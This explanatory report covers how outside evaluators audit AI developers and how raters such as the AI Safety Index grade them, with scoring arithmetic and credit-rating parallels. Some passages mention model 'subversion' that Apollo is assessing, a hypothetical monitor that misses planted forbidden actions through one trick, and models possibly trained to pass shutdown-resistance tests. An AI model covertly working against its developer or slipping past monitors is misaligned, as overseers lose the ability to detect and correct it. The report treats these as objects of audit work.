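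### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with METR's six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators might also work for other developers, but it says it will try to share details when a question requires them.

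METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. In return, METR researchers outside the team can't see its work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects.

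Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unfavourable review. Readers should bear this in mind if SecureBio publishes a favourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing.

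Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November and linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September. The four assessors have quite different jobs.

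METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It will be able to query versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what the model did and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying such questions would have. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

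Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, so thezvi thinks the job looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

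The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. Its six researchers have four months to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

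For this work, OpenAI gives Apollo relevant code and training data, training-run results with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering.

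OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

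The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. It also makes the logs very important, because without them an assessor who hears about a real failure may be able to publish little more than that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

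### The September pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many safety researchers said the November terms fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She thinks these conversations matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

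Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could give each assessor different terms and have the final say on much of what they investigated. thezvi also thinks the programme breaks the promise, but he welcomes it because he considers the partners credible and the questions worth asking.

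OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can follow a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

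The critics are right that OpenAI fell short of its own pledge about two months after making it. Employees can usually talk to colleagues without asking the company first, and the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the shortfall. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to that pledge. But Ahmad also has a point, because reading the rewards from an unreleased model's training is far more access than testers had in the usual week before a release.

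### What the access is worth

Outside testers need a model's training data and logs to answer some questions, however many API calls they can make. John Steidley of Palisade Research gave an example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, outsiders can't tell without those records whether it is really cooperative or whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

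The drawback of these terms is that the developer chooses where the auditor looks. Apollo's third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If a model attempted it in March and the agreed period starts in April, Apollo could do excellent work and correctly report that it found no attempts. A reader who skipped the description of the scope would wrongly believe that there had been none, even though neither Apollo nor OpenAI had said anything untrue.

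The developer also decides whether to invite the auditor back. Apollo Research argues that outsiders can develop special skill in detecting scheming by working with many developers, but only if inspections of training runs become normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative company. Information barriers between teams, like METR's at Anthropic, protect secrets but probably make it harder to pass on that skill.

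Each developer has less power over an outside tester when several take part in the same exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If one of them dropped out of the next round, readers would notice and ask why, whereas they might never learn that a developer had declined to renew a private contract.

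Redactions do less harm when the auditor may describe them. Suppose an auditor plants 200 forbidden actions in Heron's logs and the developer's monitor misses 30 of them, nearly all because of one trick. The developer has a fair reason to hide the trick, since other agents or attackers could copy it, and it wants to remove the number too. If the auditor has to cut both without comment, the public report might read:

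> We tested the monitoring system and shared several suggestions for improvement.

If she may describe what is missing, it could read:

> We measured how often the monitor misses forbidden actions. The developer removed the rate and our description of the main cause. Both were important to our conclusion that the monitor isn't good enough for Heron to work unsupervised. We accept the reason for removing the cause, but we don't think publishing the rate would help an attacker.

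The second version contains no secrets, but a customer reading it would learn that the monitor has a serious weakness, that one cause explains much of it, and that the auditor disagrees with one of the cuts. The customer could then ask the developer for the rate before letting Heron run unsupervised.

METR already tells readers something about what was removed from its reports or withheld from the public. Its *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, discloses that METR had read five passages missing from the public version and tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.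 The terms of the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring didn't give METR and Redwood an independent right to make even these disclosures.

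## How are companies rated without their consent?

Organizations that rate AI companies without their consent rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-documented attempt to grade companies on that material. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, includes about 85 pages of the evidence used for grading, so outsiders can trace much of how the graders arrived at each letter grade.

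### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The institute first chose the companies. It looked at the Arena leaderboard of 11 April 2026 for those with models near the top, checked that they were still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

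Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers companies' published plans for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
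- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10) covers published system prompts, voluntary pledges, incident reports and lobbying.

The evidence came from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports, plus a 34-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July or METR's access to Anthropic in October.

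Seven outside experts (six academics and the head of a campaign group) volunteered to grade the companies. Not all of them graded every domain, but in each domain they were assigned, they gave every company a letter from A+ to F, using a short description of what each letter means. For example, an A for current harms requires "no meaningful safety failures". The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked.

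The institute converted the letters into numbers: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. If three experts gave Heron's developer a B, a C+ and a C− for governance, its score in that domain would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 1.7)/3, or 2.33.

| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
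|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
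| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Press accounts disagree about the lower half of the ranking. A story from the news agency AFP, carried by NDTV, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the full report and its two-page summary put Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The AFP story also contradicted itself by placing xAI seventh and "just ahead of" DeepSeek. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) has Meta fourth and xAI seventh, which matches the report.

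### How much the small gaps mean

The letters make some differences look larger than they are. Judging by the published scores, the institute appears to have rounded each score down to a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the report wrongly gives it that grade. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter instead, xAI and DeepSeek would have got a D−, and only Mistral would have failed.

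Outsiders can't tell how far the experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't report their spread or how many experts graded each domain. The experts' comments show some disagreement. On whistleblowing, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of retaliation at these companies.

If five experts graded each domain and their grades for a company had a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of a domain score would be 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points. For the average of six domains it would be about 0.09, and for the difference between two companies about 0.13. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba would be too small to indicate a difference. Alibaba's lead of 0.22 over xAI would be 1.7 standard errors, which is only weak evidence of a difference, but Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai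 would be fairly strong evidence. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If an expert favoured one company in every domain, the real uncertainty would be larger.

The equal weighting of domains also affects the scores. If the experts weighted indicators equally within each domain, one indicator of existential safety would count for 4.2% of the total and one of information sharing for 1.7%, because the first domain has 4 indicators and the second has 10. xAI scores below two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, mostly because of the current harms domain. If the domain letter grades follow the same rule as the overall ones, the three companies would be roughly level without that domain, with xAI's average between 0.64 and 0.78 and the other two between about 0.64 and 0.72.

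### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI's ratings cover much less and use a stricter rubric. SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The criteria come from risk management in other dangerous industries and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company can score well by writing a good framework, even if its engineers don't follow it.

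AI Lab Watch was largely the work of Zach Stein-Perlman. He scored what companies were doing to prevent catastrophes, using mostly public information and criteria and weights he chose. As of July 2026, he hadn't updated the site since September 2025, so it's better to treat its scores as a historical record.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's conduct, from model tests to lobbying | What a company's safety framework commits it to | A company's work to prevent catastrophes |
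| Main evidence | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a survey | Published frameworks | Public information |
| Rubric | 37 indicators, with weights left to the experts | 65 criteria with fixed weights | One person's criteria and weights |
| Last update, as of July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 |

The three ratings aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, although its own panel does the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, adding newer work. If SaferAI overlooked a commitment in a framework, its rating and the Institute's could be wrong in the same way, and readers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

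### How to score silence

The hardest choice for all these raters is how to rate a company that has published nothing. The institute's evidence lists five kinds of biological and chemical risk test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but only "Not Mentioned" for the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. That entry doesn't show whether the companies ran any tests, but the experts gave all three an F for risk assessment.

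The institute scores 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10, with an explicit rule of giving 0 where it has no information. DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0 for every feature. All nine companies got 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing system works, although one of them could be doing this privately.

Suppose a rater has a list of 100 good practices. Heron's developer discloses its position on 60 of them and meets 45 of those. Outsiders don't know whether it meets the other 40, so its true score could be anywhere from 45%, if it meets none of them, to 85%, if it meets them all.

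| Rule | Score | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Count silence as failure | 45% | Publishing good practices, or claiming to follow them |
| Score only disclosed practices | 75% | Staying silent about failures |
| Guess that the developer meets half of the rest | 65% | Staying silent when the truth is worse than the guess |
| Publish the whole range | 45% to 85% | Disclosure, which narrows the range |

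Scoring only disclosed practices is the easiest rule to exploit. If the developer stopped disclosing its 15 failures, it would score 45 out of 45, or 100%, without improving anything. If undisclosed practices counted as failures, hiding those 15 would not change its score.

The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. For example, a rival might disclose its position on 90 practices and meet 50 of them. It would beat Heron's developer by 50% to 45% if the rater counts undisclosed practices as failures, but lose by 56% to 75% if the rater counts only disclosed practices. The rival's true score is between 50% and 60%, so Heron's developer is certainly better if it meets at least 16 of its 40 undisclosed practices, but the rater doesn't know whether it does.

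It makes sense for SaferAI to count silence as failure, because the public can't hold a company to a commitment it hasn't published. This makes less sense in a rating of what companies do, where silence is only evidence of poor practice, and the strength of that evidence depends on how easily the company could have spoken. A company with a good whistleblowing policy would lose almost nothing by publishing it, so silence suggests that the policy is weak or doesn't exist. Silence about how a company protects its model weights from thieves is weaker evidence, because the company has much better reasons to keep that secret.

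The institute can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it, so the index has no indicator for this spending. Companies therefore lose no marks for keeping their defences secret, and one with very poor defences could still get a good grade.

A lack of reported incidents can improve a company's rating. The institute's evidence on whistleblowing lists disputes at Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly because journalists follow those companies closely. The institute found no reports about DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. An expert who treats this as a clean record would rate these three companies higher because they get less scrutiny.

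Counting silence as failure is probably the best default for things that a company could safely publish, since it gives every company a reason to disclose more. But a rater should print the range next to the score, because "45%, and possibly as high as 85%" gives a very different impression from "45%".

### Why two ratings of one company differ

No published study seems to have measured how well raters of AI companies agree, and there are too few companies for a correlation to mean much. The best evidence comes from corporate sustainability ratings, which investors use to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six of these raters in *Aggregate Confusion*. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

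Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- Differences in scope explained 38% of it. One rater might count lobbying, for example, and another might leave it out.
- Differences in measurement explained 56%. Two raters might both grade how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
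- Differences in weights explained only 6%.

They also found that raters who thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. The index could have the same problem, because one expert may grade a company in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may deserve to, but experts' good overall impression of the company would produce the same pattern.

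In July 2025, two raters ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, with 22% to Google DeepMind's 20%. The Future of Life Institute put Meta clearly behind, with a D to Google DeepMind's C−, in the edition of its index announced in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

The difference in scope probably explains much of this. SaferAI looked only at Meta's safety framework, while the institute also graded the company's benchmark results, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. In the 2026 edition, Meta scored highest on safety frameworks. If the institute had graded only that domain, Meta's score would have been at least 1.7 instead of 1.32.

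Measurement can differ even where the scope is the same. SaferAI's analysts and the institute's experts can read the same paragraph of Meta's framework and disagree about whether it sets a real threshold. The weights differ too, since SaferAI fixes them in advance and the institute lets each expert decide. Outsiders can't measure these two effects separately, because the institute doesn't publish a score for each indicator or the weights its experts used. Weights mattered little in the sustainability ratings, but they may matter more in an index that leaves them to individual judgement.

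### What the raters stand to gain

A rater that takes no money from the companies it grades may still have reasons to skew its results. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes a similar aim from SaferAI, which wants to improve risk management and make companies more accountable. Attention to their ratings helps both organisations achieve these aims.

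The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States in early 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute news page. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough" and that the industry needs binding standards. A report in which every company does badly supports this argument better than one in which several do well.

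This incentive gives readers more reason to doubt the low grades than the ranking. If the experts were too strict with every company, all the scores would fall, but Anthropic would still be ahead of Meta. The headline result that no company scored above a C+ depends much more on how strict the experts were.

Some of the indicators are harder to defend. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it's safe. In its evidence, the institute calls this "the FLI's superintelligence statement". A careful company could reasonably refuse to sign it.

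With equal weights within the domain, these two indicators could together move a company's overall score by up to 0.14 points. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither. This difference could easily account for Z.ai's 0.01-point lead.

The lobbying indicator is easier to justify, because customers can learn something about a company's priorities if it praises safety in public but fights a safety law in private. But the indicator also favours companies that support the same laws as the institute. Its effect on the main results is limited, because the top four companies would stay in the same order even without the whole information-sharing domain.

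Personal and financial ties could push the other way. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, though his company xAI still got an F. There's no public evidence that any of these ties affected a grade. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first in July 2025, which is some reassurance, although the two ratings rely on overlapping evidence.

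SaferAI has an interest in the kind of risk management that its ratings promote, and some of its staff helped write the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for deeper outside audits. Stein-Perlman's project had the more basic problem that nobody has to keep an unsolicited rating up to date, so an old score can stay online long after the company has changed.

Surprising results attract more press attention. "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" is one of the institute's key findings, and news reports repeated it. But this edition added one expert and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so part of any change in a company's grade since the winter edition may come from changes in the index.

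The raters' safeguards address some of these concerns. The most useful is publishing the evidence, because it lets readers catch mistakes that the grades alone wouldn't reveal. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran trials with people to see whether its flagship model helps them cause harm. But its evidence for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions early results from a laboratory trial of this kind. That trial may have used an earlier model.

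SaferAI's fixed weights also limit how much an analyst's general opinion of a company can affect its score, at least compared with a panel that chooses its own weights. They don't make the criteria neutral, since someone still had to choose the 65 criteria and decide how much each one counts.

Using an outside panel keeps the institute's staff from setting the grades, but they still choose the indicators and collect the evidence. The institute says it picked experts who have no conflicts of interest. That may be true of their finances, but several have strong public views. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment for the Future of Life Institute website. Such people often know the subject well, so excluding them would be a mistake. The institute could instead publish each expert's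 grades without names. Readers could then see whether one or two strict graders decided a result, and recalculate the ranking without them.

Companies can add information through the survey, and anyone can send corrections by email. Both help correct factual errors, but a company has little reason to report an error in its favour. Corrections from companies will therefore tend to raise grades, even if every correction is accurate.

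## How do developers respond to ratings they did not request?

A company that gets a grade it didn't ask for can ignore the rater, answer its questions, dispute its method, publish more, change what it does, or advertise a good grade. Some companies respond to one rater but not another. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, didn't reply to the team behind Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, but it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. Anthropic answered that survey too, but it didn't write a report for the Stanford index in 2025, though it had written one the year before.

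### Silence and objections

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, Axios reported. They are also the four lowest-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index. They averaged 0.58 on the index's scale from 0 to 4.3, compared with 1.83 for the five companies that answered.

Answering probably helps a company's grade. The indicator for taking part is worth at most 0.07 points with equal weights, but the answers themselves can matter more. According to the Future of Life Institute, 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing policies, 6 about outside testing before release and 3 about models that companies use internally, and companies publish little about any of these. But a company with no whistleblowing policy has little to gain from answering 16 questions about one. So the gap in scores could arise because answers raise grades, because weaker companies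 don't answer, or both.

Participation hasn't grown. Fortune (2025) reported that five companies answered the winter 2025 survey, when the institute was grading eight companies instead of nine.

Mistral, which came last in its first appearance in the index, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to the story carried by NDTV. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so outsiders can study them in ways that closed developers rarely allow. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers publishing weights, although graders could count it as support for outside research. One indicator does cover how well a company stops people from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights.

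But much of the index doesn't depend on how a company distributes its models. An open developer can protect whistleblowers, publish a plan for severe risks and test a model before releasing it. Z.ai and Alibaba also produce open models, and both scored higher than xAI, whose models are closed. Krishan makes a similar point about xAI and DeepSeek, which scored similarly even though DeepSeek's models are open. Mistral also isn't a purely open developer, since Mistral Medium 3, the flagship model that Stanford's raters assessed in 2025, was available only through an API. Mistral's objection might justify a better grade for current harms, but it doesn't explain an F for governance.

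Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says it contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral could have used the survey to explain which indicators were unfair to it. OpenAI did better in its dispute with ARC Prize that summer by backing its complaint with measurements.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford index is the longest record of how AI companies respond to a rater. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each by disclosing the relevant information, even if it is unflattering. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and who tested it before release, and 36 cover its use, including incident reports and usage policies.

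| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Raters searched public documents, and companies could contest the scores | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports, which could include new disclosures | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies wrote reports, and the raters compiled 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

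The 21-point rise in 2024 came mostly from new disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators that year. If each indicator earned a point, these disclosures account for about four-fifths of the rise. The rest could come from older information that the raters missed in 2023, or from the change in which companies were rated, since two left and six joined.

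The index probably caused many of these disclosures, because companies made them in reports they wrote for it. Some companies also set up internal processes to prepare the reports. But only seven months separated the two editions, so the rise is weak evidence that companies had begun to build or test their models differently. Some of the new information was just that a company hadn't used human labour to create its training data.

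Roughly half of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI to the index. All four scored below average, and without them the average would have been about 49. The other half came from a combination of the departure of five companies, the new indicators and a real decline in disclosure.

Some of the new indicators were stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as requiring companies to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. These adjustments keep the index relevant but make its averages a poor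 measure of progress. The raters could fix much of this problem by also scoring each year's companies on the old indicators.

Changes within single companies are more informative. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Both wrote their own reports in both years, so a switch to less informed raters can't explain either fall. Amazon also wrote its own reports and faced the same new indicators, but lost only 2 points. The clearest case of a real decline is the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of these in 2025.

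According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 developers the raters contacted that year sent reports. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses.

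The raters scored six companies that refused to help, including Anthropic and xAI, because these companies seemed too important to leave out. They did not score others that refused, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which they considered less essential. If companies with little to disclose were the most likely to refuse, the published average is too high.

The raters sent each company they scored a draft, which it could dispute. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Readers benefit when this corrects an error or brings out new information, but a company that doesn't reply to the draft misses the chance to gain points this way.

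### Why unsolicited credit ratings are lower

Credit rating agencies have much more experience than AI auditors do of rating companies that didn't ask. Poon (2003), in *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?*, studied 265 firms in 15 countries that Standard & Poor's rated between 1998 and 2000, and found that unsolicited ratings were lower than solicited ones. Poon and Firth (2005), in *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?*, found the same for 1,060 bank ratings. The three main explanations are that weaker firms don't ask for ratings, that agencies are more cautious when they know less, and that agencies use low ratings to press firms to pay.

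In Poon's data, firms that hadn't requested a rating had weaker finances, which could explain why their ratings were lower across the whole sample. Among Japanese firms, though, unsolicited ratings were still lower after Poon accounted for the firms' main financial characteristics.

A fairer test is to check whether firms that didn't ask for a rating later default less often than firms with the same rating that did. If so, the agency was too harsh on them. Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010) applied this test in *Rating opaque borrowers*, using defaults outside the United States between 1996 and 2006. They found strong evidence that unsolicited bank ratings were too low, especially for banks that outsiders found harder to assess. This suggests the agency was being cautious, because an agency that only wanted to punish banks for not paying would have no obvious reason to be harsher on opaque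 ones. For industrial firms and insurers, they couldn't rule out that unsolicited ratings were lower because weaker firms hadn't asked to be rated.

Other evidence points away from bias. Byoun, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014) found in *Are unsolicited ratings biased?* that firms' shares did badly in the long run after new unsolicited ratings. If the ratings had been too harsh, the shares should have done better than the ratings implied. Gibert (2020) shows in *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* that honest agencies could produce the observed gap if borrowers can veto a rating before publication. Government debt also fits this account, because the stronger government borrowers are the ones with unsolicited ratings.

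### How a threat can work without biased ratings

Even perfectly accurate ratings don't rule out pressure to pay. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) explain why in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*. In their model, an agency charges a share of the value that its rating adds to a firm:

fee = agency's share × (firm's value with the rating − firm's value if it refuses)

Suppose a sound firm is worth $100 million with a high rating and $90 million with no rating, and the agency charges 20% of the difference, or $2 million. If the agency can give the firm a low rating for refusing to pay, which would cut its value to $70 million, the fee rises to $6 million, although neither the firm nor its high rating has changed.

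The threat of a low unsolicited rating works only if the firm believes the agency would publish it. The agency gets no fee for such a rating, but publishing it improves the agency's reputation, because investors see that it isn't inflating grades to win customers. The sound firm therefore expects a low rating if it refuses to pay, so it pays. Only weak firms receive unsolicited ratings, which are low and accurate. A researcher who compared ratings with defaults would find no bias, even though the threat had tripled the fee.

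In the model, the agency has more reason to sell inflated ratings to weak firms if the threat of an unsolicited rating raises fees a lot. If the threat raises fees only a little, the gain in reputation makes the agency stricter overall, which helps investors, so the model doesn't imply that regulators should ban unsolicited ratings.

The best-known company allegedly pressured to pay through unsolicited ratings is the German insurer Hannover Re. Its former finance chief, Herbert Haas, recalled a Moody's official telling him in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover refused, and within weeks Moody's published an unsolicited rating one notch below Standard & Poor's rating. Moody's then lowered it repeatedly while still trying to sell Hannover its services. After a three-notch downgrade in March 2003, Hannover's share price fell 10%. Two agencies that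 Hannover did pay kept their ratings high. These events suggest that Moody's used its ratings as pressure, but the paid agencies could have been too generous, and the account of the conversation comes from Hannover's side.

### What applies to AI raters

An AI rater that sells nothing to the companies it grades can't be using low unsolicited ratings to press them to buy better ones. The other two explanations for low ratings apply easily to AI companies. Those with poor practices have less reason to answer a survey, and raters who know little about a company often count its silence against it.

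Raters also miss information that companies have published. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the human team's search. The agent found information on an average of 13 indicators per company that the humans had missed, while the humans found information on 8 that the agent had missed. The team used both sets of findings, but a rater who searched only once would have scored these companies too low.

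Part of Fulghieri and colleagues' argument also applies when the rater charges no fee. An AI rater can gain credibility by being harsh, and a company that expects a harsh grade for staying silent has a reason to cooperate. The rater gets answers and attention instead of money. This is a much better use of pressure because the public can read the answers, but it can still make a company's grade depend partly on how well it treats the rater.

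Commercial testers such as Vals AI could have a conflict of interest, because a bad ranking could give a developer a reason to buy their help. The existence of this incentive isn't evidence that Vals has acted on it. A commercial tester could reduce suspicion by publishing which of the ranked companies pay it and when they started.

Testing AI raters for excessive caution, as Bannier and colleagues did for credit agencies, would require an outcome comparable to a default. Researchers could use serious incidents, comparing companies that answered the rater's questions with companies that received the same grade without answering. But the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and journalists watch some much more closely than others.

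### Do badly rated companies improve?

The best-known study of this question is about environmental ratings. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, examined several hundred American firms. It compared how their toxic chemical emissions changed after KLD, which graded firms for socially responsible investors, began rating many more firms.

Firms that got a poor rating improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that could still improve cheaply. KLD chose when to expand its coverage, so firms didn't pick the moment of their first rating, which makes the comparison more convincing than a rise in grades alone. Poorly rated firms might still have improved without the rating, since a firm that does unusually badly in one period often does better in the next.

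This is encouraging for AI raters, but the cheapest way for AI developers to improve is often to publish a document. They can publish a whistleblowing policy in a week, whereas delaying a model until its safeguards are ready may cost them a lot of money.

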